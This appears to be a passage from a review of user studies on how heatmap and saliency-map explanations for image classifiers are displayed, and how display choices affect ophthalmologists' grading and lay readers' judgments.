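A doctor may like a heatmap, read it correctly, or make a better decision because of it, and none of these guarantees the others. Reading one correctly means forming a true belief about which parts of the image the network relied on, and how heavily. For example, a doctor may see from a highlight on the camera notch that the network relied on the notch, yet grade the eye no better.

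The 2019 trial changed how the same attributions were drawn, but it measured only people's preferences. Other researchers have measured how people read attributions or make decisions with them, but few also kept the attributions the same.

### Heatmaps and diagnosis

*Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* shares three authors with a companion study of diagnosis, *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (Sayres, Taly and colleagues, 2019). In that study, ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 fundus images from 1,612 patients with diabetes. Five were general ophthalmologists, four were retina specialists and one was still training as a specialist. They graded images without help, with a chart of the model's predicted grades, or with the chart plus a heatmap. The researchers compared these grades with an adjudicated reference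 standard, in which experts had settled their disagreements.

| Assistance | Sensitivity for moderate or worse disease (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 79.4% (72.3–86.5) | 96.6% (95.9–97.4) |
| Grades only | 87.5% (85.1–89.9) | 96.1% (95.5–96.7) |
| Grades plus heatmap | 88.7% (84.9–92.5) | 95.5% (94.8–96.1) |

Most of the benefit came from the grades. Out of 100 patients with moderate or worse disease, the doctors missed about 21 without help, 12 or 13 when they saw the grades, and 11 when they also saw the heatmap. The last difference could be due to chance, and Sayres and colleagues conclude that for most cases the heatmap added nothing beyond the grades.

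The averages combine two opposite effects. With grades plus heatmap, the doctors became more accurate on patients who had retinopathy (P < 0.001) and less accurate on patients who did not (P = 0.006). The loss hardly shows in the specificity column, probably because specificity here falls only when a doctor wrongly reports moderate or worse disease. Accuracy requires the exact grade, so calling a healthy eye "mild" lowers accuracy but not specificity.

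One possible cause is scaling. If software scales each heatmap to its own maximum, even a healthy eye gets a bright spot, and a doctor who looks hard at it may think they see a lesion that isn't there. This would fit the complaints about irrelevant highlights in the preference trial. But Sayres and colleagues varied only whether doctors saw a heatmap, not how it was drawn, so we can't tell from their study whether milder clipping or outlines would have prevented the mistakes.

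Heatmaps may still be worth showing in some cases. Taly, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading*, an earlier version of the abstract based on fewer readers, list three cases where the heatmap helped more than grades alone: eyes with some disease about which the model was uncertain, poor photographs, and advanced disease with signs that doctors often missed, such as scars from laser treatment. Both kinds of assistance made the doctors slower and more confident, but they sped up with practice, most sharply with the heatmap.

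In *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence*, Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues (2025) describe a screening tool built by the University Hospital of Navarre in Spain, where general practitioners do the first round of screening. The tool computes Integrated Gradients and groups nearby pixels into clusters. It circles each cluster only when it predicts retinopathy serious enough to refer. Pinto and colleagues cite the companion study for this rule and give longer grading time as the reason, although the loss of accuracy on healthy patients seems a better reason.

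However, the rule depends on the model's prediction, not the patient's true condition. The hospital tested the model against the majority opinion of three ophthalmologists and found a specificity of 95.2% for retinopathy. About one in twenty eyes without referable disease would therefore still get circles, which would support a wrong prediction.

After the hospital introduced the tool, the share of screenings that led to an in-person eye examination rose from 3.08% in 2018–2019 to 4.65% in 2022–2023, even though the general practitioners referred fewer patients. This increase can't be credited to the circles, because the doctors also received a recommendation and an enhanced photograph, and the study had no control group. The doctors also responded very differently to the same display. One accepted 23% of the tool's proposals to refer a patient and another accepted 87%, though some of those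 proposals were for unreadable photographs and came without circles.

### Masks, contours and heatmaps

*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) is the closest test of drawing style. The researchers used Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse, smooth map of important regions, on photographs of everyday objects. They drew the same maps in three styles. A binary mask shows only the regions above a threshold, contours trace lines of equal importance, and a heatmap colors every pixel. Ninety people, most of them probably with little background in AI, each saw one style for 60 trials.

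In each trial, the participant saw a photograph with one object outlined, together with nine versions of the same map, each showing a different range of values. The participant selected every version they judged to capture the object faithfully, or none. Zhao and colleagues compared the number selected with an overlap score, which is the area shared by the map and the object divided by the total area they cover. They deliberately chose maps with low scores, because people can recognize a perfect match even when the map isn't carefully drawn.

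| Drawing | Extra versions accepted for each 0.1 of overlap | Versions accepted (of nine) when the map covered too much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binary mask | 0.44 | 2.63 |
| Contours | 0.85 | 4.24 |
| Heatmap | 0.80 | 3.90 |

People became more willing to accept the map as the true overlap rose, and their willingness increased almost twice as fast with contours or heatmaps as with masks. People who saw contours or heatmaps could apparently discount the weaker regions, which a mask draws like the strong ones. Contours and heatmaps didn't differ significantly, but participants rated contours as more mental effort (5.6 against 4.97 on a standard workload questionnaire).

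Since the attributions stayed the same, the drawing must have caused the difference. This is some evidence for Graphical Integrity and against the outline version, which also draws strong and weak regions the same way. But a steeper slope doesn't quite show that people read the attributions correctly, because no particular number of versions was the right answer, and participants judged whether a map matched an object, not what the network had relied on.

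For heatmaps, the lower threshold of the value range affected people's judgments most. Widening or narrowing the range around the same midpoint made little difference. If this held for retinal heatmaps, designers who clip attributions should worry more about how many weak ones they remove than about where they cap the strong ones. It may well not hold, because Grad-CAM's smooth maps probably lack the few extreme pixels that make clipping necessary for Integrated Gradients.

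Across the three styles, participants also accepted more versions of maps that covered too much than of maps that covered too little, with averages of 3.59 and 2.41. The ophthalmologists in the preference trial, by contrast, usually chose the picture with less highlighting.

The difference in tasks probably explains much of this. Zhao and colleagues had outlined the object, so a participant could see that a highlight had spilled onto the grass beside a dog and ignore it. A doctor looking for tiny lesions has no outline and has to check each extra highlight in case it marks a lesion. The doctors were also experts, and they saw scattered pixels from Integrated Gradients instead of one smooth blob. People's tolerance for loose highlighting around a known object is therefore weak evidence of what doctors will tolerate or what will mislead them.

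### Ratings and performance

If people's ratings tracked how well they read a heatmap, a preference trial would be an easier substitute for a reading test. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) measured both in 166 people with degrees in information or communication technology. Each participant saw heatmaps from one of three methods: Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation, or LIME, which changes parts of an image and records how the prediction responds. For each of 12 object categories, participants studied three example heatmaps, estimated how often the network labeled that category correctly, and then predicted which of six more images it would get right.

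The Grad-CAM group's estimates were off by 18 percentage points on average, compared with about 20 for Guided Backpropagation and 21 for LIME. On the six further images, the groups were wrong 37%, 39% and 40% of the time, in the same order, compared with about 50% for guessing. The Grad-CAM group did significantly better than the LIME group on both tasks, but significantly better than the Guided Backpropagation group only on the estimates. The groups reported nearly the same trust and satisfaction, so readers' ratings didn't show which heatmaps had helped them.

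A different method, Guided Backpropagation, did best on the mathematical scores. It came first on four of seven, although its heatmaps had hardly changed when Adebayo's team randomized the network. Two of the seven scores measure how concentrated a heatmap is, and Guided Backpropagation came first on one and last on the other, so Kares and colleagues may have read one of the scales backward. If they did, more concentrated heatmaps went with better estimates for Guided Backpropagation, as Morphological Clarity would predict. For Grad-CAM, one of the two scores still shows the opposite relationship. Neither result is strong, because there were only 12 categories.

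In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) varied the heatmap colors and found a similar gap between how people felt and how well they performed. They recruited 455 people online, 78 of whom reported a visual impairment, most often color blindness. Participants saw 16 images with heatmaps and judged whether the network's prediction was correct. Everyone saw heatmaps from one attribution method in three color schemes: blue-white-red, a softer version called Coolwarm, and Cividis, which was designed for people with color-vision deficiency.

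Accuracy was 51.4%, close to guessing, while average confidence was 73%. Participants seem to have accepted about 70% of the correct predictions and 67% of the wrong ones, so the heatmaps barely helped them tell the two apart. Labarta and colleagues report that color made no difference to performance. This is weak evidence that color doesn't matter, because a better color scheme can't raise scores on a task that almost nobody can do. Their published tests also compare impaired with unimpaired participants within each color scheme, not one scheme with another.

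Impaired participants did report less confidence, more effort and lower efficiency. Surprisingly, these gaps were larger with Cividis than with blue-white-red. For confidence, the effect size was 0.46 with Cividis and 0.30 with blue-white-red, where 0 means no difference. But the statistics for Cividis don't fit the stated sample. An effect of 0.46 among 455 people would give a p-value far below one in a million, but Labarta and colleagues report 0.0016, which fits a group of about 110. If only some participants contributed to the Cividis result, the larger gap may reflect differences between participants rather than the colors. Each person saw only one attribution method, but Labarta and colleagues don't say whether each person saw the same images in every color scheme.

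### The photograph behind the heatmap

Kares and colleagues showed each group a different attribution method, and the background also differed. Grad-CAM's colors lay over a clearly visible photograph, LIME's photograph was faint, and Guided Backpropagation had no photograph behind it. All three groups could see the original photograph just above, but only the Grad-CAM group could match highlights to objects without looking back and forth. They acknowledge that this may explain part of Grad-CAM's lead, in which case their result would support Layer Separation as much as Grad-CAM.

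*SketchXplain* makes a more direct comparison. Besides the skin images, it tested pictures of facial expressions on 176 people, who saw each picture for between a thirtieth and a sixth of a second in the main study. They then named the expression and picked out the facial movements they had noticed, such as a raised eyebrow. One type of picture was a Grad-CAM heatmap alone, and another was a photograph masked with the heatmap so that the important regions of the face stayed visible. People named the network's predicted expression far less accurately from the heatmap alone than from the masked photograph.

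That comparison presented the same attributions in different ways, but it doesn't show whether people read attributions better with a photograph behind them. Someone who sees a smiling mouth can answer "happy" without learning anything from the heatmap. The authors acknowledge that this gives the masked photograph an unfair advantage.

Their line drawings also did better than the heatmap alone. At the shortest exposure, people named the predicted expression more accurately from the drawings than from the full photograph, perhaps because a photograph contains too much detail to take in at a glance. At longer exposures, people recalled more facial movements from the drawings than from any other picture except the photograph.

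However, these drawings contain much more than attributions. The software extracts lines from the photograph and adjusts them until another AI model scores them as similar to both the photograph and the predicted label. A drawing optimized to look "happy" will naturally make people answer "happy", whether or not the network relied on those lines. The experiment therefore shows that a sketch can communicate a prediction quickly, but not that people understand the reasons for the prediction any better.

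### Sliders and other controls

Sundararajan and colleagues suggested a slider for adjusting the amount of clipping. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) tried a similar slider with 24 people, some of them experienced birdwatchers, who examined explanations of a bird-identification model. Participants compared static explanations with three interactive kinds. The first had the slider, which hid less important parts, the second named a part of the bird when the user pointed at it, and the third let the user edit the bird and see how the explanation changed.

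Half of the participants said the slider made explanations less overwhelming by letting them control how much they saw. Participants significantly preferred the version with pop-up names to the static one. Many found the editing tool confusing because several things changed at once. Participants didn't rate their understanding of the model significantly higher with any of the tools.

The researchers asked participants to name the most and least important parts of each bird according to the explanation. They had made the explanations themselves and knew the answers, so they could have at least partly measured how correctly people read them. They reported ratings, rankings and comments, but not how often people answered correctly with each version.

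The study also wasn't a controlled test of how attributions are drawn. Each explanation used a different bird, and the heatmap with a slider replaced the color gradient with a binary mask, the style people did worst with in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues. A fairer test would keep the gradient and let the slider change only the threshold.

Panigrahi and colleagues also warn that interactive controls could encourage confirmation bias. The experiment with masks and contours gives some support to this concern, because participants favored settings that made the map fit the object. They favored high thresholds, which shrank the map, when it covered too much, and low thresholds when it covered too little. Zhao and colleagues had asked them to fit the map to the object, but a doctor using a slider might do this unprompted.

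A simpler option is to let doctors turn the heatmap off. According to the review *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, the companion study on diagnosis let doctors turn the assistance on and off. This would help a doctor who finds the highlights distracting. It is less useful for preventing errors on healthy patients, because a doctor would have to know that an eye was healthy before knowing to turn the heatmap off.
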